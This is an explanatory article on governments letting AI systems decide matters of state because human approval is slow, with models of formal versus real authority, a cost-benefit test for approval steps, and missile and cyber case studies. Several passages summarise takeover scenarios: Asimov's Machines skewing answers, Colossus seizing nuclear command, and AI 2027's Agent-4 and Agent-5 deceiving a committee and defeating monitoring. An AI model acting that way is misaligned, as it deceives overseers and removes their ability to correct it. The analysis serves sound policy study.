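# Governments ceding decisions to AI because human approval is too slow

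## What it means for a government to cede decisions to an AI

A government cedes decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) when it lets an AI system decide a matter of state, or keeps human sign-off in name only, because officials judge that human approval is too slow. The decision can be as small as one family's housing benefit or as large as a nuclear launch. Mathematicians, economists, novelists and technology executives have written about versions of this scenario, mostly without a common vocabulary.

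A government cedes a decision when it lets an AI system's output take effect without a human judgment that could realistically have changed it. Many procedures require a named person to approve an action before it happens, and that requirement can remain long after the approval has stopped affecting the outcome. If the person who signs lacks the time, information or power to refuse, the approval is nominal and the government has ceded the decision, even though the law still names a human as the decision-maker.

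A leader who asks an AI for advice has not yet ceded a decision to it if he has other opinions to compare and can easily ignore the advice. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, acknowledged that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank, argued in The Washington Times (2025) that Kristersson was outsourcing at least part of his decision-making. That seems too strong a description of asking for a second opinion.

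A government can cede some kinds of decisions and keep others. It can pre-delegate, which means granting authority in advance to act under stated conditions without asking again. Ministers then give up the decision about each act but still set the operating limits, the bounds within which a system may act alone. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about control in general, which they define as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that control has levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. They also treat control as relative to a particular person or group. On that view, a ministry might be in control of a system while the citizens the ministry governs are not.

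### Formal and real authority

The idea that one person can sign off on a decision that someone else has effectively made is much older than modern AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) developed an economic theory of it, which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. The paper's examples include boards that formally answer to shareholders but in practice answer to top executives, and the president of a country, who really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

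A government can cede a decision to an AI system while keeping the formal right to make it. For example, a transport minister might have to choose which of forty road schemes to fund. An AI system has read and ranked the bids, drafted the funding order and recommended that she sign it. She has full formal authority and can strike out a scheme or send the whole list back. But she has only one evening and a two-page summary. To overrule the ranking, she would need information about a bid that the summary leaves out, and the system is her only source for it. So she signs, and the system has real authority over the road budget. Governments rarely transfer the formal right itself, although Albania gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025.

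It would be easy to call this minister lazy. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that she is behaving quite sensibly. In the model a principal (here the minister) and an agent (here the system) each try to find out what the available projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E, the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If she stays uninformed and the agent does not, the agent's favourite goes through, and on average it is worth αB to her, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two sides' interests agree. If neither learns anything, nothing happens and she gets zero. With g(E) for the effort that finding out costs her, her expected gain is

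E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The system's choice prevails when it understands a file and the minister does not. This happens with probability (1 − E)·e, where E is the minister's chance of understanding a file and e is the system's. Suppose, with invented figures, that the minister understands one file in ten and the system nine in ten. The system then decides 81% of cases, the minister decides 10%, and the remaining 9% lapse because neither understands them.

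The formula implies that an uninformed minister signs whenever α is above zero, whether it is 0.3 or 0.9, so a long run of signatures is no evidence that the system serves her purposes well. The benefit to her of learning more, per unit of E, is B·(1 − e·α). This shrinks as the system gets better, which gives her a good reason to check less. With α at 0.9, the benefit is 0.55B when the system is informed half the time and only 0.19B when it is informed nine times in ten.

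Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates while their superiors keep formal authority. One is overload, since a superior with too many files has little time for each. Another is urgency, and a third is splitting oversight among several superiors who must all agree before they intervene. Aghion and Tirole also mention company directors who take no interest until the documents arrive, and then have no choice but to approve the annual report.

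The theory applies imperfectly to machines. Aghion and Tirole wrote about human subordinates, and one of their main arguments for handing over formal authority is that an agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to gather information. Software needs no such incentive, so this argument for delegation seems not to apply to it. Aghion and Tirole also assume that the principal knows α, but a minister using a system trained by an outside company may have no good estimate of it.

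### Where the person stands, and how long decisions take

Engineers and military planners usually describe human involvement by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must authorise each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone to authorise or stop it. For example, an air-defence battery may fire only when the operator presses a button for each shot, fire unless the operator cancels, or fire by itself, with the operator learning of it afterwards.

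These labels do not settle whether a government has ceded the decision. An operator in the loop who has three seconds, one recommendation and no independent view of the target gives only nominal approval. A supervisor on the loop who has ten minutes and a clear picture may have more real authority, even though the supervisor's approval is not required.

The time available depends on what the state is deciding. The ranges below are orders of magnitude for decisions people make by ordinary means, and some cases fall well outside them.

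| Kind of decision | Example | Time people normally take |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | Shooting down an incoming missile; approving a planned air strike | Seconds to minutes for the first; hours to days for the second |
| Cyber response | Cutting an infected network off; retaliating against a foreign state | Minutes to hours for the first; days to weeks for the second |
| Administration | Granting a visa, a permit or a benefit | Days to months |
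| National strategy | Signing a treaty, entering a war, setting industrial policy | Weeks to years, but hours or days in a crisis |

The complaint that human approval is too slow covers different problems. In missile defence and in the first minutes of a cyberattack, the opponent sets the pace, and a late answer may be useless. A single visa application is seldom urgent, but a backlog of half a million is, and the officials handling it are overloaded. Speed usually matters least in national strategy. A head of government normally has time to think about a treaty, but may have no way to tell whether the system's advice is better than the foreign ministry's.

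### Neighbouring scenarios

A government cedes a decision to an AI when officials hand it over, usually for reasons they could defend in public. This differs from the best-known story about dangerous AI, in which the system takes power against its operators' will. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an advocacy essay against building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work), discusses both under one heading. It describes a chief executive and a military commander whose systems repeatedly give good advice, and asks when the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". The essay predicts that people will grant some powers and AI systems will acquire others. That is plausible, but the two problems need different remedies, because security measures that may stop a system from taking authority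 would not stop an official who keeps giving it away.

Ceding decisions to an AI also differs from a coup by people who use AI. If a general or a company head deliberately turns obedient systems against the constitution, human beings are still in charge, though illegitimately. A government can cede its decisions without anyone planning it.

Ceding is also narrower than what researchers call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence across a whole economy, culture and state as AI takes over the work that once made people necessary. Ceding involves a specific public body and specific decisions, so in principle one can ask when human approval stopped mattering.

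Any of these routes might end in loss of control, a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, whether they gave control away or the system took it. Chin and colleagues note that many authors reserve the phrase for takeover by a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. They define it more broadly, and argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone can stop people from achieving their goals. For example, a ministry that depends on a system it does not understand can lose control of policy even if the system pursues no goal.

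### Early statements, 1950 to 1966

The subject appeared first in fiction. "The Evitable Conflict" is the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). It is set in 2052, in a world where four regional administrations run the economy on the calculations of supercomputers called the Machines (Deseret News, 2026). Small things have started to go wrong, such as a surplus of steel and a canal that is two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that executives hostile to the Machines are ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he plans to outlaw the society these executives belong to. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are causing the problems themselves, and that the hostile executives lose their posts as a result. She explains that each act of disobedience becomes data for the next calculation, so a Machine can skew its next answer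 just enough that an executive who disobeys it still does what is best.

The story is relevant because the Machines have no formal authority. Byerley observes that they cannot enforce obedience. People can refuse at any time, but refusing no longer makes a difference. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, climate and war. Asimov leaves open whether she is right. She admits that her account is a guess, and the Machine will not confirm it.

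Ten years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the argument about speed in a nonfiction article in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. He granted that we may understand any machine sooner or later. But machines act much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so we may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, when our criticism is too late to matter. He gave the example of a driver whose car has hit the wall by the time he reacts.

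A second step in the argument gets less attention and may matter more for governments. Wiener wrote that the power to stop a machine is not enough, because one also has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no signals arrive from the limbs. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier. The harm comes from the lag between what the machine does and what its owner understands, even though nothing in the factory happens at superhuman speed. The same kind of lag can occur in a benefits office as well as in a missile battery.

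Wiener applied this to nuclear war. He thought learning machines might well come to program the pushing of the button, and since nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, designers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He also compared such machines to the educated Greek slave, who must often have dominated his Roman master. In that comparison the master has formal authority and the slave has real authority, a distinction Aghion and Tirole drew 37 years later. Wiener had little evidence beyond checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. His article is an argument about time and information, and it contains no observations of governments.

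In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the president of a future United States of North America gives a computer sole command of the nuclear arsenal because it will answer an attack without panic or hesitation. Its builders have made it tamper-proof so that no enemy can disable it. Colossus then discovers a Soviet counterpart, and the two machines demand a link. When the governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. Unlike Asimov's Co-ordinator, Jones's president transfers formal authority too, in a single act. The protection against tampering that made the deterrent credible also prevents him from taking the arsenal back.

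### Present-day versions

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the general argument in 2024 in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.) It has five premises:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
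2. People will therefore allocate most decisions to AI systems wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will often be able to make decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their skill lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans do not control the future, it will be bad by human values.

Ceding decisions is the second premise of the AI Impacts argument. The first premise, superiority, can be met by being cheaper or faster as well as by thinking better, so a system that reasons no better than a civil servant but answers in a second could satisfy it. The third premise concerns AI taking power, and a government could cede a great deal without that happening. The last two are much broader claims about civilisation, and someone who rejects both could still object to a minister signing what she cannot assess.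 The main counterargument on the page is that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far more capable than they are.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom Grace and her co-authors list as a probable supporter, offered an analogy in 2023 that bears on the minister's difficulty. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Many apply, and the child cannot tell from interviews or trial periods who has his interests at heart and who only appears to. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he holds all the formal authority but does not know α.

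Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described how a government might cede decisions to an AI at a banking conference in July 2025. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he named three "scary categories". In the first, an adversary gets superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and misuses it. The second, which he called loss of control, covered only an AI that resists being switched off. In the third, which he found hardest to picture, systems "accidentally take over the world" because people rely on them without understanding them, and without anyone intending harm. He asked what would happen if a president could do no better than follow the recommendation of some future "ChatGPT-7", and could not really understand it either. Following it might be right in each case,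 but together these cases would move a large part of a society's decision-making to the system.

Altman supported this with an analogy to chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, he said, a person choosing among a computer's suggestions played better than either alone, until the programs grew so strong that the person only made the play worse. He put that period at two or three months, which is far too short, since teams of people and computers were still winning open tournaments in 2005, eight years after the match. But he was right about the order of events, and about the implication that keeping a human in the loop can eventually make decisions worse. The analogy is weaker in that chess games have clear results, so after a few hundred of them anybody can see that the human is making the play worse. A president faces one war or financial crisis at a time and never learns how the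 rejected option would have gone, and so might come to believe that the machine knows better long before that is true, or only long after.

Altman has since returned to this theme. According to the episode summary for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he worries more about accidental persuasion by AI than about intentional takeover. In Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he asks when the president of a major country will be unable to do the job without heavy use of AI. Altman sells AI, so he has an interest in making it sound formidable, but he has little interest in telling bankers that relying on it could be dangerous.

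The most detailed account of a handover is a forecast written as a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes an American company, OpenBrain, that is two months ahead of a Chinese rival. The story has two endings, and officials lose authority in the "race" ending. In it, safety researchers find circumstantial evidence that the company's best system, Agent-4, is working against its makers. A joint committee of company executives and government representatives hears both sides and votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

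From there authority moves in small steps, each with a reason. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, and the committee, pleased with its results, gives it more autonomy, including over defence research, while leaving the monitoring in place. Cabinet members, leading legislators and military commanders gain access to it and talk to it for hours a day. Within months, losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend together. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and the monitoring no longer works. It then persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the top commanders set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese systems make the same case in Beijing. No law in the story abolishes the approval step, but by 2029 human leadership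 is a charade. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as one possible future among many and says that its uncertainty grows considerably for events after 2026. According to a note added in November 2025, 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI in the forecasts at publication, and the median estimates were somewhat later. The dates matter less here than the reasons officials defer to the AI. They do so partly because the advice is excellent and the rival is close, and partly because Agent-5 keeps evidence against it from reaching the committee. Without the deception, the ending would probably change a good deal, but the deference might not, since a truthful Agent-5 would give the same busy officials even better grounds for saying yes.

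## When waiting for a human costs more than it saves

People who want governments to delegate decisions to AI make two arguments. One is that some harms arrive faster than officials can confer, so even a correct human decision comes too late. The other is that an AI system may decide better than the official who checks it, in which case the check does harm even if it takes no time.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, makes the argument about speed well. Military planners often divide decision-making into a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI can make the first two steps almost instant, but the whole loop still runs at human speed if a person has to make the decision. An opponent who lets a machine run all four steps could be faster by orders of magnitude. The article limits this claim to a narrow class of decisions, with cyber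 defence as the easiest case. It accepts that people add real value in planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel.

The article's second argument is that people stayed in the loop until a few years ago because no machine could do the whole job. Now a system can find a flaw in a program and exploit it with little or no human help, and in some narrow tasks it does better than the people it assists. For example, Google's AI system Big Sleep found an unknown flaw in the database program SQLite before any human defender did. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had identified more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software, many of which had survived decades of expert review. These examples are good evidence that machines can find flaws that people miss, but much weaker evidence that they can decide what a government should do about one.

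### A test for an approval step

Both arguments fit into one comparison. Suppose an AI system proposes an action, and a government must choose between letting it take effect at once and having a person review it first. Let

- e be the AI's error rate,
- L the loss from each error,
- c the share of errors the reviewer catches,
- t the minutes the review takes,
- k the cost of each minute of delay, and
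- v the expected loss from wrong refusals, in which the reviewer blocks an action that was right.

Without a review, the expected loss per decision is e × L. With one, the errors that slip through cost (1 − c) × e × L, and the government also pays k × t for the delay and v for the wrong refusals. The approval step is therefore worth keeping when

c × e × L > k × t + v.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system decides when to disconnect parts of a government network that may be under attack. The system is wrong 1% of the time, each error costs $10 million, and a human reviewer catches half of the errors. Review therefore saves an average of 0.5 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $50,000, per decision. If review takes thirty minutes and each minute of delay costs $1,000, the delay costs $30,000 and the government should keep the review. If each minute costs $5,000, the delay costs $150,000 and the government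 should drop it.

These calculations leave out v. In the cheaper case, the margin is $20,000. A reviewer who wrongly blocked one decision in fifty, at a cost of $1 million each time, would eliminate that margin.

A shorter review causes less delay but also catches fewer errors. Suppose a reviewer finds half of the remaining errors in each half-hour. A ten-minute review then catches about 21% of the errors, which saves about $20,600, but the delay, at $5,000 a minute, costs $50,000. The first minute of review saves the most, about $2,300, so if a minute of delay costs more than that, no review of any length saves more than it costs.

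The argument that AI decides better does not depend on delay, so we can set k to zero. If a system gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, a reviewer might catch 50 of those errors but wrongly block 2% of the 9,900 good decisions, which is 198. If a wrong refusal does a quarter as much harm as an error, the review roughly breaks even. With a better system that makes only 10 errors, the same reviewer would catch 5 and still block about 200 good decisions, so the review would do far more harm than good. As in Altman's point about chess, a reviewer whose skill stays the same becomes a burden as the machine improves.

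So far every error has cost the same. Suppose that once in 100,000 decisions the system also makes an error that costs $100 billion, such as shutting down the national payment system for days. If the reviewer catches half of these too, review saves a further 0.5 × 0.00001 × $100 billion, or $500,000 per decision. The total saving is now $550,000, more than the $150,000 cost of the delay, so review is worth the wait. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions, with delay at $5,000 a minute throughout.

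| The $100 billion error | Review saves, per decision | Delay costs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never happens | $50,000 | $150,000 | Drop the review |
| 1 in 100,000; reviewer catches half | $550,000 | $150,000 | Keep it |
| 1 in 100,000; reviewer catches a tenth | $150,000 | $150,000 | No difference |
| 1 in 1,000,000; reviewer catches half | $100,000 | $150,000 | Drop it |

Anyone who cites a rare disaster to defend human approval also has to consider the rare disasters that the delay might cause. If the half-hour wait allows an attack to do $100 billion of damage once in 100,000 decisions, waiting costs an extra $1 million per decision on average, and the government should drop the review after all.

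### The numbers nobody knows

Officials can time a review, and they can estimate the rate of ordinary errors from a few thousand past decisions. The share of errors that reviewers catch, c, is harder to estimate because it requires knowing about the errors they missed. If an official approves a system's refusal of a visa to a harmless applicant, probably nothing will ever reveal the mistake. An agency can plant known errors among the real cases and count how many its reviewers find, but that measures c only for the kinds of error the testers thought of. The share also falls as reviewers come to trust a system and check it less. It may well be lowest for rare errors, because a reviewer who has never seen one does not know what to look for.

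The rate of rare errors is even harder to estimate. In the example, the review is worth keeping if the $100 billion error happens more often than once in 500,000 decisions. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, an agency would have to observe about 1.5 million decisions without such an error. (A standard rule of thumb is that after n trials without an event, the event's rate is probably below 3/n.) At 100 decisions a day, this would take 41 years, and the supplier would replace the software many times in that time. Simulations are faster, but they include only the dangers their designers imagined, which is the weakness Wiener saw in training machines on war games.

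Two officials who agree on everything measurable can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one puts the chance of disaster at one in 100,000 and the other at one in a million. I doubt better data will settle this for most decisions that matter. The test is still useful because it requires both officials to state the probability they are assuming.

### Warning times for missiles

A constant cost per minute is a simplification. In missile defence, delay costs almost nothing until a deadline and then costs a great deal.

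Ship defence has some of the shortest deadlines. Because of the Earth's curvature, a radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about a minute and a half, and one three times as fast takes about half a minute. In that time, the crew must detect the missile, identify it and fire early enough for their own weapon to reach it. Close-in guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx can therefore search, track and fire automatically once the crew has switched them to that mode. If a person needs twenty seconds to approve each shot and only ten remain, requiring approval means losing the ship, however many errors it might have prevented. This seems to me the clearest case for delegation, although people can still decide in advance, without hurry, whether to switch the gun to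 automatic.

A nuclear warning leaves more time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), long-range missiles from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines closer to the coast might take half that. In a launch timeline by Global Zero (2020), which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, an American infrared satellite detects the missile's hot plume one minute after launch. A president who wants to fire land-based missiles before they are destroyed must also leave enough time for them to get away. A 1975 RAND report in the National Security Archive's (2019) collection of declassified documents estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

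Together these figures leave about 22 minutes between detection and the last useful moment to decide for a missile from Russia, and about seven for one from a nearby submarine. In that time officers have to confirm the attack, reach the president, explain the options and receive an answer. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of this to absorb the information and choose, an estimate repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Time was already short around 1960, when the United States deployed its first ballistic-missile warning radars, which gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive.

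A ship that fires in time destroys the incoming missile and survives, but a president who launches in time does not stop the incoming warheads. Launching saves only the American missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos. The president faces this deadline because American policy is to be able to launch before impact. The alternative is to absorb the attack and strike back with the remaining forces. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that this would give the president more time and reduce the chance of retaliating against a false alarm, though any nuclear detonation on American soil would be catastrophic.

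Congress ordered a study of how to give presidents more time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The resulting report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), separated decisions made in minutes from those made over hours or days, and looked for ways to relieve the pressure in each case. Forces and communications that can survive an attack reduce what a president loses by waiting (a lower k in the test). Better warning before an attack provides more minutes. Training senior advisers and preparing a crisis handbook in advance should help people catch more errors in the minutes they have. The study rejected giving up the option of a prompt launch, because the visible ability to respond quickly helps to deter an attack. This is also a fair objection to the test, which counts losses only after an alarm. But the study also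 shows that a government can often make more time for a human decision, and need not treat the losses from delay as fixed.

### Petrov's decision in 1983

Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a computerised early-warning system reported an American missile launch. Keating (2026) recounts in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Petrov took the risk of not alerting his superiors to an attack because he believed, correctly, that the alarm was false. The system had reported only five missiles, and he later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few.

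Petrov's check was worth the time it took by almost any estimate. If the attack had been real, his doubts would have taken up some of the few minutes the Soviet leadership had. If the leadership had acted on the false alarm, it could have started a nuclear war. Petrov also had an idea of what an American first strike would look like, which the computer lacked. A reviewer who saw only the computer's output and had no independent reason to doubt it would have been much less likely to catch the error.

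Petrov did not control the launch, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so war was not certain without his check. One success also doesn't show how many other officers in his position would have done the same. In the terms of the test, his case shows that c can be above zero for the errors that matter most, but it provides little evidence of how large c is.

Keating describes a case that reflects less well on human judgment. CNN reported in September 2026 that the American military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, and it was entirely false. Military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. Keating takes this as an example of automation bias, and having a person in the loop did not prevent the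 false report. CNN did not establish how the error came to light, but someone found it before the boarding, which would have been impossible if the operation had followed the report within seconds. Delay sometimes helps even when reviewers show no special insight, because it leaves time for contrary information to arrive.

### How fast attackers use software flaws

Advocates of delegation rely heavily on figures from cyber security. The Cipher Brief article calls the case for speed there a matter of arithmetic and cites an industry tracker, the Zero Day Clock, on the average time between when a software flaw is disclosed and when attackers are first seen exploiting it. According to the article, this average fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025, and both a week and a day in 2026. The tracker projects an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. If defenders really had only a minute,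 they could not wait for human approval.

The method matters a good deal here. As Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* explains, the tracker takes publicly listed flaws from the US government's National Vulnerability Database and keeps those that attackers have demonstrably used. It identifies these mainly from two catalogues, one kept by the American cyber agency CISA and the other by the company VulnCheck. For each flaw it subtracts the date of publication from the date of the first sign of exploitation. A negative result means that the attack came first. It then groups the flaws by the year in their identifiers and calculates a median and a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest 5%. These are some of the results in its table, which an audit checked in May 2026:

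| Year of flaw | Trimmed mean, days | Median, days | Exploited by the day of publication | Flaws counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 830 | 771 | 19% | 273 |
| 2020 | 487 | 231 | 23% | 359 |
| 2022 | 263 | 68 | 34% | 450 |
| 2024 | 53 | 0.5 | 48% | 620 |
| 2025 | 21 | 0 | 54% | 483 |
| 2026 | 2.4 | 0 | 68% | 44 |

The table supports all of the article's milestones except the last, because the 2026 mean was still above one day. That mean came from only 44 flaws. *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026), a blog post for a security company, gives a later 2026 average of minus 23 hours.

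These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploit, so they do not show that a typical flaw comes under attack within a day. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* states that about 3,500 of some 235,000 flaws published since 2018 (roughly 1.5%) qualified for the data. It also states that recent values are too low, because recent flaws have not been public long enough to show long delays before exploitation. By May 2026, a flaw published that January could show a delay of about four months at most, while one from 2018 could show a delay of eight years.

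The early values may be wrong in the opposite direction. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points out that almost nobody systematically recorded exploitation in 2018. CISA's catalogue did not exist until late 2021, and it records when CISA added a flaw, which can be long after the first attack. The tracker tries to compensate by using the dates when exploit code appeared, but some of its early gaps are probably still too long. If early gaps are too long and recent gaps too short, both errors make the fall look steeper than it was. Jericho also objects that the official listing date is often not the date of disclosure. For example, a flaw in the mail program Sendmail became public in 1983 but has an identifier from 1999. He works on a rival commercial database, so he has a stake in this, but he reports a large discrepancy. For 2024, the tracker had 320 flaws that attackers used on or before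 the day of disclosure, and his database had 89.

Google's separate figures also show a fall. Its threat researchers measured an average of 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation often began before a patch existed. The direction therefore seems right, but Google's average fell by about 70 days and the tracker's by about 800, so I would not put much weight on the tracker's starting point of more than two years.

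The projections deserve even less trust. According to an earlier description of its method, the Zero Day Clock fits an exponential decay curve to the yearly medians. Such a curve keeps falling toward zero without reaching it, so it must eventually cross one hour and one minute whatever attackers do, and it cannot produce the negative average that Gerlach reports. Late exploitation, once counted, can also turn a negative average positive. Gerlach argues that it will not change the minus sign, but that holds only for a single flaw. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 10 days before its publication, another on the day of publication, a third 5 days after and a fourth 400 days after. The average is minus 1.7 days until the fourth attack happens, and then it becomes about 99 days.

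Even if the figures were exact, they would support automation more than they support removing approval. When attackers exploit a flaw before it is disclosed, defenders have no patch to approve, so faster approval would not help them. Speed does matter after disclosure. Gerlach cites Google's finding that attackers exploited 12% of flaws within a day of a patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month (presumably of the flaws they exploited at all), while organisations take a median of about 20 days to test and install a fix. But if a manager's approval takes one hour of those 20 days, removing it saves about 0.2% of the time. Automating the testing as well could save most of the time, and a person could still spend an hour checking the result.

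Other decisions in cyber defence easily pass the test for delegation. Kutscher reports that the median time between a break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group, which may then deploy ransomware, fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. Automatically disconnecting one suspicious laptop makes sense. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, each error costs $500 of an employee's work and a reviewer would catch half of the errors, review saves an average of $12.50 per disconnection, which is probably less than a minute of delay costs. However, intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and in espionage cases for 122 days. In most of these cases, the defenders lost far more time before noticing the intruder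 than they could have lost waiting for approval. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

### Whether thinking time is the bottleneck

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that governments are slow because people think slowly, an assumption behind much of the case for delegation. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected dozens of claims about cyber conflict from the literature and considered how AI might affect each. His assessments, which he calls preliminary, are expert judgments and include no measurements of how long states take.

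Lohn expects AI to speed up technical work that takes people a long time, such as finding flaws, taking apart unfamiliar programs and writing patches, much more than tasks like scanning a network or changing a permission. Computers already do those tasks quickly, and large neural networks are slow by digital standards, so AI will probably add little there.

Whole operations are slower than these technical steps because people and bureaucracies have to work out what they want. Lohn writes that the pace at this level depends more on "brazenness and willingness to delegate". This partly supports the advocates, since a government that delegates more will usually act sooner. But he doubts that even superhuman machines would remove the delay entirely. The people with a stake in an operation have different preferences, many of them unstated, and someone has to learn them before anyone can say which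 option is best.

Suppose a foreign state has hacked a country's ports, and an AI system prepares five possible responses in two seconds. The defence ministry wants to disable the attackers' servers. The intelligence service has been secretly reading those servers for a year and wants to leave them alone, and the foreign ministry is about to sign a trade agreement with the attacker. They might need a week to agree, and would spend hardly any of it analysing the five responses. If the government lets the system act at once, it saves the week only because the system chooses between the ministries on its own. Officials also can't apply the test to such a decision, because the ministries must agree on what would count as an error before they can agree on values for e and L.

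Ministries can settle some of these disputes before a crisis, so that delegation saves time without taking the choice away from them. But they may delegate before doing so. Lohn suggests that fear that an adversary will delegate decisions to AI could do more than advances in capability to bring AI into operational and strategic decisions.

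## How rivalry between states removes the approval step

A government that considers human approval worth the delay can still drop it if it expects a rival to act without approval. The delegation test treats the harm from each minute of delay as fixed, but in a conflict that harm depends partly on how fast the other side acts. If an enemy starts firing without waiting for approval, each minute a government spends on review becomes more harmful, even though its own systems and reviewers have not changed. Each government therefore has to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too.

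### Two games

Two invented games show possible outcomes of this rivalry. In each game, two states choose whether to keep or drop an approval step. Each pair of numbers gives a state's own payoff first and its rival's second, and higher numbers are better.

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| The state drops it, the rival keeps it | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
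| The state keeps it, the rival drops it | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Both drop it | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |

If automation works well and the faster side wins, rival states face a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. If its rival keeps human approval, a state gets a payoff of 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops approval, the state gets 2 by dropping and 1 by keeping. Dropping approval is better in both cases, so both states drop it and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they had when both kept it. This can happen even if neither government is reckless or mistaken about the other.

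In the stag hunt model, automation causes serious accidents, such as firing on a friendly aircraft or turning a skirmish into a war. (The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave to chase a hare.) Each state gets a payoff of 3 if both keep human approval, but a state that drops it alone gets 2, so a state that trusts its rival to keep approval does best to keep it too. If the rival has dropped it, keeping approval gives 1 and dropping it gives 1.5. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both states keep approval and one where both drop it.

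Which of the two happens depends on what each state believes the other will do. If a state thinks its rival will drop approval with probability p, keeping its own approval step gives it 3 − 2p on average and dropping it gives 2 − 0.5p. Keeping the step is better as long as p is below two-thirds, so a government that puts p at 50% will keep it. If an alarming intelligence report raises that estimate to 70%, the government will drop the step. Even if the report was false, the rival may then drop approval too, because it now has a good reason to.

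Real rivals may face different payoffs. Suppose a state that is short of soldiers has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, while its better-staffed enemy has those of the stag hunt. The short-staffed state drops approval whatever its enemy does. The enemy would have preferred that both states keep approval, but it now gets 1.5 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it, so one state's shortage leads both to drop approval.

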